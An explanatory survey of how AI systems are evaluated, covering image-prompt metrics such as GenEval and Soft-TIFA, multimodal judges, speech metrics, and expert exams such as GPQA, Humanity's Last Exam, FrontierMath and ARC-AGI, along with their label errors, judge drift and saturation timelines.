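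TIFA, from 2023, uses questions to check a picture against its prompt. A language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers, and a visual question-answering (VQA) model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of answers that match. For the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", the language model might write seven questions, one for each of the two numbers, the two objects, the colour, the material and the position. If the picture has five bicycles but everything else is right, it scores 6/7, or 86%, and the failed question shows what went wrong. But the language model may leave out part of a long prompt, and the VQA model may miscount.

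VQAScore, from 2024, asks a single question:

score = probability that the VQA model answers "Yes" to "Does this image show {prompt}?"

This accounts for the VQA model's uncertainty. A hesitant yes might give 0.55 and a confident one 0.98, whereas TIFA would count both as 1. But the score doesn't show which part of the prompt the picture failed to match, and Marjit and colleagues note that it can miss small distortions and local mistakes. Both metrics mainly check whether the picture matches the content of the prompt, so if the bicycles have bent wheels but the right number, colour and position, the picture can still get full marks.

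### How GenEval drifted from human judgment

GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, has 553 short prompts that test whether an image generator can produce the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Developers have reported GenEval scores for many well-known image models. Its grading program first runs an object detector, trained on a collection of labelled everyday photographs called COCO, which draws a box around each object it recognises. To check a colour, the program masks the background inside the box and uses CLIP to choose the closest colour name. To check a position, it compares the coordinates of two boxes.

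GenEval struggles to mask the background behind objects with holes, which can spoil its colour check. It may also reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the objects' bounding boxes overlap too much. At its release, though, its verdicts matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether this still held. They generated images for all 553 prompts with eight models from 2022 to 2025. Developers now often have a language model expand a short prompt before the image model uses it, so the researchers also tested six of the models with expanded prompts, making 14 sets of 553 images. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, giving 23,226 annotations, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images. A separate question about image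 quality helped the annotators keep the two judgments apart.

| Model | GenEval, original prompts | People, original prompts | GenEval, expanded prompts | People, expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
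| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

For the two models that predate GenEval, the automatic score was within about 3 points of the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's 2025 model, it was 17.7 points too low. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap "benchmark drift". The 17.7-point gap is much larger than the 2-to-3-point gains many papers report on GenEval. GenEval failed 24.6% of Gemini's images and people failed only 6.9%, so people passed at least 72% of the images that GenEval failed.

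The drift also changed the ranking. GenEval ranked Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, open models from ByteDance and Alibaba, while people ranked it first. In the human scores, Gemini led Qwen-Image by only four images, which is not statistically significant, but it led Bagel by about 30 images, or about three standard errors.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to changes in the images. COCO usually shows dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one generated by Bagel as a bench, with a confidence of 0.86.

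Part of the gap would have opened even if the detector had been as accurate on new images as on old ones. Suppose GenEval always misjudges 17% of good images and 17% of bad ones, in line with its 83% agreement at release. A model that people score at 42.5 would then get about 45 from GenEval, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. A model that people score at 93.1 would get about 78, because it produces too few bad images for those wrongly passed to offset the good ones wrongly failed. A constant error rate could account for most of Gemini's gap, but it can't explain why that gap is so much larger than Qwen-Image's, since people gave the two models nearly the same score.

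The low automatic scores hid GenEval's saturation. With expanded prompts, people scored the four latest models between 94.8 and 96.7, and the gap between the highest and lowest was not statistically significant. GenEval's automatic scoring put them between 79.6 and 87.2, which suggested that the models differed clearly and had room to improve. Flux.1-dev, one of the four, dates from August 2024, so the benchmark had been close to saturation for more than a year before the audit.

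### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues describe a conflict in replacing such a benchmark: the prompts must be hard for current image generators but easy for the judge model that grades the results. Every good generator can draw one dog, which is easy to grade. Many will fail to draw seven flamingos behind five croissants, but the judge must then count the flamingos correctly. Even a good balance can be lost as generators improve and their pictures change while the judge stays the same.

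GenEval 2 makes prompts harder by combining simple parts. It has 800 prompts with three to ten parts each, where a part is an object, an attribute such as a colour or number, or a relation such as "behind" or "chasing". Half of its 40 objects come from COCO. People checked each part separately on half of the benchmark. One person labelled each image, because all three annotators in a trial had agreed on 91% of 200 items.

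A prompt counts as correct only if every part is right, so small error rates compound. If a generator gets each part right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get a three-part prompt right 73% of the time (0.9³) and a ten-part prompt about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Qwen-Image had the best results with expanded prompts, getting 85.3% of the parts and 35.8% of whole prompts right. If mistakes at that rate were independent, about 38% of whole prompts would be right across the range of prompt lengths. But on the longest prompts the leading models scored close to zero, which is worse than independent mistakes would predict. Longer prompts have room for more numbers and relations, which models get wrong most often, and for more attributes that can end up on the wrong object.

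To grade the pictures, the researchers combined TIFA and VQAScore into Soft-TIFA. A template produces one question for each part of the prompt, so no part is left out. A VQA model then gives the probability of the right answer to each question, and Soft-TIFA averages these probabilities in two ways. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of parts that are correct. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n probabilities, falls further when one part is wrong and is meant to reflect whether the picture matches the whole prompt.

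The researchers measured agreement with people by AUROC, the probability that a metric scores a random correct image above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. When all three metrics used the same VQA model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. VQAScore reached only 91.2% with GPT-4o, a larger model.

Soft-TIFA's scores still overestimate how many prompts a model gets right. If nine parts have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.10, the geometric mean is 0.76, but a person would probably fail the picture. On the original prompts, people judged 31.0% of Gemini's pictures correct, but its Soft-TIFA score was 44.6. The other seven models' scores were about 3 to 9 points too high. The metric largely preserved the human ranking, so it works better for comparing models than for measuring how often they succeed.

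Kamath and colleagues also tested how judges age, using three generations of Qwen's VQA model from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each model agreed well with people about image generators older than itself and less well about newer ones. This is better evidence of ageing than the growing gap in GenEval's scores, because agreement was measured by AUROC, which the share of correct pictures does not directly affect. However, newer generators' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, possibly because simple questions about single parts are easier to answer from an unfamiliar kind of picture, but the researchers expect that it could also drift over a longer period.

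### Preference metrics and the guidance setting

A picture can match its prompt and still be ugly, so researchers have trained metrics such as HPS v2 and ImageReward on people's choices between pictures. *Guidance Matters (2026)* found that developers can raise these scores by changing one setting, even when the pictures get worse.

The setting belongs to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two predictions:

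prediction = without prompt + ω × (with prompt − without prompt)

Raising the guidance scale ω makes a picture follow the prompt more closely, but too high a value produces garish colours and visible flaws. For "an astronaut riding a horse", the HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the picture had started to deteriorate. Most of the metrics in the study also rose over this range. The exceptions were PickScore (another preference metric) and a predictor of aesthetic quality.

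The researchers suggest that people's liking for colourful pictures explains the result. Saturated pictures often win in the training data, so the metric learns to reward saturation, even beyond the point where people would stop liking it. A high scale also raises scores on CLIP-based metrics by bringing the picture closer to the words of the prompt.

This bias has affected research on new guidance methods. The researchers calculated the strength of ordinary guidance equivalent to each of eight methods, then compared the two. All eight methods won less often than they had against the standard setting, and raising the ordinary guidance scale alone could compete with most of them. The researchers created one of the eight as a demonstration. It blanks out random words of the prompt to create an extra, weaker prediction, and it raised the preference scores without really improving the pictures.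 Another method, designed to prevent oversaturation, did poorly on many metrics.

### Multimodal judges compared with people

Since about 2023, researchers have also used multimodal models, which accept pictures and sometimes sound or video, as general judges. These judges can have the same biases as text judges and may also misread the picture.

Charts allow a direct comparison between grading code and grading pictures. In *From Charts to Code*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built 2,186 tasks in which a model writes a program that draws a chart. They considered an older test, ChartMimic, too easy by then because GPT-4o scored over 82% on it. One of their metrics uses fixed rules to compare the chart elements that the program creates with those in a reference program. Another uses GPT-5-mini to compare the finished charts. On tasks that required editing a chart, GPT-5.2 averaged 72.2 on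 the code-based evaluation and 33.4 on the picture-based one. When models had to reproduce a chart from an image, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro under the fixed rules (79.9 to 78.7) but lower when GPT-5-mini judged the pictures (43.7 to 45.4).

Twenty computer science students also rated the charts, and their scores correlated strongly with the picture judge's. This supports using the judge to rank charts, but it doesn't show whether 33 is the right score, because a judge that consistently scores too low can still rank charts as people do.

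*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison for generated and edited images, including posters, diagrams and screenshots. It draws on about 20,000 annotations of images from 14 models. Three people rated each image on four qualities, and so did an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often each person, and the judge, put a pair of images in the same order as the average of two people did. The last column is the judge's average score minus the human average, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

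| Quality | Person and other people | Judge and people | Judge's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 0.77 | 0.79 | −0.07 |
| Visual appeal | 0.73 | 0.76 | −0.01 |
| Logical consistency | 0.71 | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Freedom from visual flaws | 0.76 | 0.75 | +0.06 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.78 | −0.02 |

The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but it was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. Its overall bias was small partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

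When models generated pictures from text alone, the judge's scores had a rank correlation with people's of 0.70 to 0.81 for nine of the ten models, but only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, which people scored highest. People also agreed with each other least about that model. Most of its pictures were very good, so small differences of opinion were enough to change their order. Average agreement across models hides this weak agreement on the best one, as it does with judges of text.

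Judges can also do better than individual experts. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled about 18,000 questions on nearly 10,000 generated images and 3,000 photographs. One of fifteen trained annotators wrote each question and at least three others checked it, except for simple questions about whether an image was real or generated. The researchers then compared 23 models with five other experts. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, beat the best expert by about 8 percentage points.

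| Subject of the questions | Best expert | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the image | 80.6% | 91.0% | 90.1% |
| Visual quality | 66.3% | 60.3% | 75.3% |
| Real or generated, and signs of it | 72.9% | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| Harmful or unfair content | 90.1% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

Gemini came first on content but 17th on visual quality. Judging by the percentages, there were 368 quality questions, so chance could explain its 6-point deficit against the expert but not its 15-point deficit against Qwen. An evaluator who chose a judge by its overall score would get a relatively poor judge of visual quality.

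Zhao and colleagues also recorded two answers to each question, one for what the picture shows and one for what its prompt asked for. The judges never saw the prompts. Their accuracy was about 10 points lower when the two answers differed, and 89% of their mistakes in those cases matched the prompt. If a hand has six fingers, a judge may say five because hands usually have five. The 89% overstates this tendency, because many of the questions offered only two options, so a wrong answer to one of these had to match the prompt. The pictures that departed from their prompts may also have been harder to interpret.

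### Answers that mix text, pictures, sound and video

*UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions that call for both text and pictures, such as a request to explain and illustrate why people can stand on the Statue of Liberty. A model drafted a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and people revised the drafts and kept only the criteria that every reviewer accepted, which left 10,417. People then graded a random 10% of GPT-5-Thinking's answers, about 100, and agreed with the automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 90% of the criteria. For whole answers, the correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.88.

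*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) found much lower agreement. Its 893 requests call for text, pictures, audio, video, documents or a mixture of these. The study gave three models tools for making pictures, sound and video. People and a judge both graded 1,499 outputs and agreed on 70.8% of them.

The two studies measured different things. In UEval, people and the judge applied the same criteria, so the 90% figure measures how accurately the judge applies a rubric. In the study by Patel and colleagues, people decided whether an output was correct without seeing the rubric, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, passed an output only if it met every criterion. The 70.8% figure therefore also depends on whether the rubric covers what people care about. Requiring every criterion had little effect on agreement, since the best alternative threshold raised it only to 73.2%.

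Patel and colleagues also report Scott's π, which measures agreement corrected for chance. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Output | Agreement | Scott's π | Number graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 74.4% | 0.31 | 281 |
| Audio | 73.6% | 0.45 | 284 |
| Text | 70.9% | 0.34 | 519 |
| Picture | 66.5% | 0.28 | 415 |

Video has the highest raw agreement but a low π. Together, these figures imply that one verdict made up about three-quarters of all the verdicts on video. If people and the judge were about equally strict, a program that always gave that verdict would have agreed with people about as often as the judge did.

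Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Li and colleagues had six models grade the same GPT-5-Thinking answers, the scores ranged from 80.0 to 85.5 for questions about landmarks, but from 56.4 to 79.4 for step-by-step drawing lessons, which people can illustrate in many ways.

### Video: a ball that bounces too high

A video metric has to check how things change from frame to frame. Suppose a prompt asks for a rubber ball dropped from one metre, and in the model's clip the ball bounces to 70 centimetres and then to 90. A real ball loses energy each time it hits the floor, so the second bounce can't be higher than the first. Yet each frame shows a realistic ball above a realistic floor. Averaging the frames' CLIPScores would give this clip as high a score as a correct one, and shuffling the frames wouldn't change the average.

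A metric that rewards similarity between neighbouring frames would detect the shuffling but not the impossible bounce, because the ball moves smoothly. It would also give its best score to a still picture, so evaluators need a separate measure of the amount of movement. The Fréchet Video Distance applies FID's formula to features from a network trained on video, which makes it sensitive to motion. But it compares collections of clips, so it can't identify this clip as wrong.

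A multimodal judge could find the mistake by comparing the heights of the bounces, if it receives enough frames. The ball takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, and about 0.76 seconds to rise to 70 centimetres and come down again, so a judge that receives one frame per second could miss the first bounce. More frames make grading more expensive, and even with them the judge still has to follow the ball's height over time.

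### Speech: two metrics near their limits

Developers often test synthetic speech by having a speech recogniser transcribe it and comparing the transcript with the script. The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, missing and added words and N is the number of words in the script. If the script is "the train to York leaves from platform nine at noon" and the transcript has "five" instead of "nine", the rate is 1/10, or 10%.

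The recogniser also makes mistakes. Suppose it gets 2% of the words wrong even in clear recordings of people, and two speech systems score 2.1% and 2.3%. On a 1,000-word script, that is 21 errors against 23, and about 20 of each would probably have occurred with a human speaker. A difference of two errors is far too small to rank the systems. A low error rate doesn't guarantee good speech either, since a flat, robotic voice may be intelligible. A recogniser that uses context might also write "crochet" correctly even when the voice wrongly pronounces the final t. Patel and colleagues' rubrics handle that case by including the pronunciation "kroh-SHAY" as a criterion.

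Listeners can rate the naturalness of synthetic speech, usually from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings into a mean opinion score. Suppose recordings of people average 4.50 and two text-to-speech systems average 4.45 and 4.40, with a standard deviation of 0.9 between ratings. With 200 ratings per system, the standard error of the difference between the systems is 0.09, nearly twice the gap of 0.05. Researchers would need about 2,500 ratings per system to make that gap statistically significant. Both systems are already within 0.1 of human recordings, so a more useful test might be whether the voice stresses the right word in a long conversation.

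### Why extra media make grading harder

Adding a medium increases the number of acceptable answers. Patel and colleagues examined outputs that people had accepted but the judge had rejected. Most showed how hard it is to write criteria that cover every good answer to a complex request. Li and colleagues also had their judge grade the reference answers, which scored 96.8% on the criteria for text but 87.8% on those for pictures. The missing points can come from the rubric, the judge or the reference, but they suggest that the highest score achievable in practice is lower for pictures.

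Evaluators also have to decide how much each quality counts. An average can hide one fatal mistake among many correct details. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested image descriptions with 10,718 criteria for 1,038 crowded images, and gave a description zero if it failed any essential criterion. If a description meets three of four essential criteria and all six of the others, an ordinary average gives it 90%, while this rule gives it zero. Such strictness makes sense when a model misreads a digit in a financial table, but it may be too harsh when a description of a painting leaves out one object.

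Some mistakes appear only when two media are compared. In a guide to folding a shirt, the text might say to fold the left sleeve while the picture shows the right one, and each could be acceptable on its own. Patel and colleagues graded each medium separately and did not check whether sound and video matched, because the judge would have had to process more combinations of media than the benchmark's questions require. UEval does include criteria for whether each picture fits its step in the text.

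Judges still perceive pictures less reliably than they read text. In Wei and colleagues' test, the best of 25 models scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o, which several image benchmarks have used as a judge, scored 12.6%. The researchers chose dense images and strict scoring, so these figures don't measure accuracy on ordinary grading questions. In *FineGRAIN* (2025), Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether multimodal judges could identify 27 kinds of mistake in pictures from five generators, and concluded that current metrics were not good enough to capture them.

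Stronger judges narrow the gap. On Zhao and colleagues' questions, overall accuracy ranged from 53% for the weakest model to more than 80% for the best two. Extra training on similar questions raised one small model, Ovis2.5-9B, from 72.8% to 80.4% on visual quality, above the best expert and every model without that training. In Kamath and colleagues' test of three generations of judges, the newer ones agreed well with people about image generators where the older ones had begun to fail.

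Developers can also train judges with fewer human labels. Marjit and colleagues used a large multimodal model to produce 250,000 training examples for two small judges, without any human ratings. They still needed human ratings to test the judges, which agreed with people better overall than existing evaluators did across 11 benchmarks.

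## Hard exams written by experts, 2023 to 2026

As scores on MMLU approached their ceiling, researchers began to write exams that only specialists could pass. Like MMLU, these exams have a fixed list of questions with short answers that a program can grade. Questions this hard take much more work to write than MMLU's did, and mistakes in them are harder to find.

### GPQA

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", appeared in November 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions. Each has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and a program compares the model's choice with the labelled one. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that other experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the same field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search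 the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both expert validators chose the labelled answer and most of the non-experts did not. The first condition removes many wrong labels, because two experts working separately will rarely pick the same wrong option as the question's writer. But it also means the expert validators' scores on the subset are not a fair human baseline, because their answers helped decide which questions were included.

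GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. In May 2026 Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research non-profit Epoch AI, called GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, from the same month, still describes GPQA Diamond as useful for telling leading models apart. That is doubtful because it has only 198 questions. If two models score around 93%, the gap between them has to be about 5 points, or ten questions, to be statistically significant.

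### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover mathematics (41%), the sciences, engineering and the humanities. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly 1,000 contributors. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation, and several leading models then tried to answer it. The question went to human reviewers only if the models failed or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse than guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submission attempts passed this filter.

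Reviewers then rated the questions in two rounds. They did not have to verify the whole explanation if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short answer. OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answers by comparing them with reference answers, so an equivalent answer in a different form can count as correct.

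GPT-4o scored about 3% when the exam launched, and the other leading models did not score much higher. The filter had removed the questions those models could answer, so the early scores are a poor measure of their specialist knowledge. Later models were not used in the filtering, so their scores are more informative. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) gives the top score in early 2026 as about 38%. A table in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 46.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro 44.3% by 1 May.

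### How filtering concentrates wrong answers

Filtering against models makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong labels, because a mislabelled question looks as if it had defeated the model, as on Dynabench. Suppose a fraction e of the submitted questions have wrong labels, and the model answers a fraction a of the sound ones correctly and never matches a wrong label. Then, among the questions that pass the filter,

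share with wrong labels = e / ( e + (1 − e)(1 − a) )

If 5% of the submissions have wrong labels, the result depends on how good the model is.

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Wrong labels among the questions that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |

As models improve, reviewers have more errors to catch. GPQA Diamond reduces these errors by requiring two experts to agree with the label. Humanity's Last Exam relied on reviewers who could skip a full check when it would take too long.

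### The audit of chemistry and biology questions

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. The researchers took the 321 chemistry and biology questions without pictures and used an AI agent called Crow to compare the official answers with the scientific literature (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Independent experts also assessed the answers. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of them and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

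One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that published lists of noble gases on Earth omit it. Another question asks how long a sterile ampoule can be used after opening. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse read the US standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately.

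The organisers responded with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule closer to FutureHouse's method. Phan and colleagues reported a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. They argued that such rates are normal for difficult material, since doctors also often disagree about complex cases.

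They are right that neither disagreement among experts nor a conflicting paper proves an answer wrong. But the instructions to reviewers required an "objectively correct, univocal answer", and a question on which experts disagree does not have one, so a strong model can lose the point for a defensible answer. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether nearer a fifth or a third of the questions in these subjects are unsuitable, and either share is large enough to distort comparisons between leading models.

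In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts reviewed each question and answer, several models tried each question eight times, and researchers at Alibaba made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two expert teams separately proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and a further expert review chose or combined these corrections, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because the team lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them. Some repairs concerned the explanation, and the uncertain questions may be sound, so these counts don't show that three-quarters of the answers were incorrect.

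The eight models tested scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up about a quarter of the exam. Some of the gain could also have come from the method, because disagreement between models and the label helped identify suspect questions. This makes errors that lower scores easier to find than errors that raise them.

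In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. Claude's 8-point lead is about four standard errors, so the exam can still distinguish the best model from the other two, but it can't distinguish GPT from Gemini. These scores are not comparable with the 46% on the original exam because the questions are different.

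### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in late 2024. More than 70 mathematicians helped produce it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the problems private.

The answer to a FrontierMath problem is a definite mathematical object, often a whole number. The model can reason and run Python before it submits a short function that returns its answer (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). A correct answer gets one point, and there is no partial credit. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that the problem writers tried to make answers "guessproof", but questions whether a correct final answer shows sound reasoning.

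The hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers designed as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's prediction that AI might not solve some of them "for decades". The first two columns of results below use either the 48 private problems of the original version or the 41 private problems of a corrected version.

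| Date | System | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 of 48 (6%) | – |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 (13%) | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 (38%) | – |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 36 of 41 (88%) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 40 of 41 (98%) |

The launch score comes from Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Google's system of cooperating agents could generate unlimited tokens, whereas Epoch AI's usual setup allows a million per problem. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September, when GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, according to henry's (2026) article for the Chinese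 technology outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Forty-one problems are too few to separate models with similar scores. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by four problems, which is not statistically significant if their scores are treated as independent. Tier 4 may therefore have stopped being useful for ranking the best models some months before the announcement.

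OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems, which raised suspicions about its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the company had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 but 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce. On the easier Tiers 1 to 3, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had seen (52% versus 42%), but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI's access also can't explain the 88% that Anthropic's model reached.

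### Checking answers that few people can find

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that the corrections raised every model's score but left the ranking much the same.

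The corrections make the rise from 48% in May to 88% in June hard to interpret. If all 19 faulty problems had wrong labels, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original version. In that case, Google's 48% was much closer to the maximum possible score than it looked, and part of the rise came from correcting the test.

Mathematicians had checked the problems before release but missed most of the errors. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) contrasts these early human checks, which flagged about one problem in 20, with the later audit, which used AI. The surest way to check an answer is to have someone else solve the problem without seeing the answer. A paid worker can do this in a few minutes for a school arithmetic problem, but a Tier 4 problem can take days for one of the few people who know the field. Reading the writer's own solution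 is quicker, but if the argument is plausible, the reader can miss the same mistake the writer did.

Models can't help much with finding wrong labels at first either. The formula for filtered questions also gives the chance that a label is wrong when a model disagrees with it. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. If a model can solve only 5% of the sound problems, a disagreement raises the chance of a wrong label to just 10.5%, because the model disagrees with nearly every label. If it can solve 90%, the chance is 53%, and it becomes useful for a person to check each disagreement. Model disagreement therefore becomes auditors' best tool for finding errors at about the time the test stops being hard.

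### ARC-AGI puzzles and the effect of the test setup

The ARC Prize Foundation, another non-profit, makes puzzles by hand that require no specialist knowledge. Ordinary people can solve them, but they are hard for models. In ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. A program checks whether every square is right.

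Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the benchmark. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1%.

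Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness is the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry forward notes of its choice. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model reached 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI used the higher score in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, to say that the model saturates the benchmark.

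The setup also affects how models rank. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. A common setup is fairer for comparing models, though it may put a model at a disadvantage if its developers trained it to work with other software. The adapted score better indicates what OpenAI's customers can get from the model if they use similar software.

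FrontierMath has had the same difficulty. OpenAI's own early scores differed from Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests the difference may come from better software around the model, more computation per problem, or a different selection of problems.

### Months from launch to saturation

| Exam | Launch | Evidence | Months to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | November 2023 | "clearly saturated" in May 2026 | at most 30 |
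| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | 87% on the corrected version in June 2026 | not saturated by then (19 months) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 46% on the original in May 2026 | not saturated by then (16 months) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 96% in November 2026 | at most 20 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | 98% on the corrected version in September 2026 | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | March 2026 | 99.9% in September 2026 | 6 |
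| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | 79% in November 2026 | not saturated by then (8 months) |

These figures depend on when somebody published a score or verdict, so the true dates may be earlier. For the ARC exams, they also use one model's score near 100%, which is a looser test than a statistical tie among several leading models.

Forecasts of saturation were too cautious. When the best FrontierMath score was 50%, Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that Epoch AI expected saturation within a year or two. The best score on Tiers 1 to 3 reached 87% in June, although the corrected answers account for some of that rise.

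### Real progress or a convenient format?

In the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham and a colleague argue that saturation is less alarming than it seems, and that a test has served its purpose if it tracks models as their scores rise from 6% to 98%. FrontierMath is the best evidence for this view, because models solved private problems that their developers had never seen. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation partly to test questions in training data, but that explanation fits public exams such as GPQA much better than private ones.

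The other view is that these exams happen to match the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, a model makes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers can repeat this millions of times without paying anyone to grade. The method works best on self-contained questions with short, checkable answers, which exam writers also choose because they are easy to grade. A model could therefore improve faster on exams than on work whose quality a program can't check.

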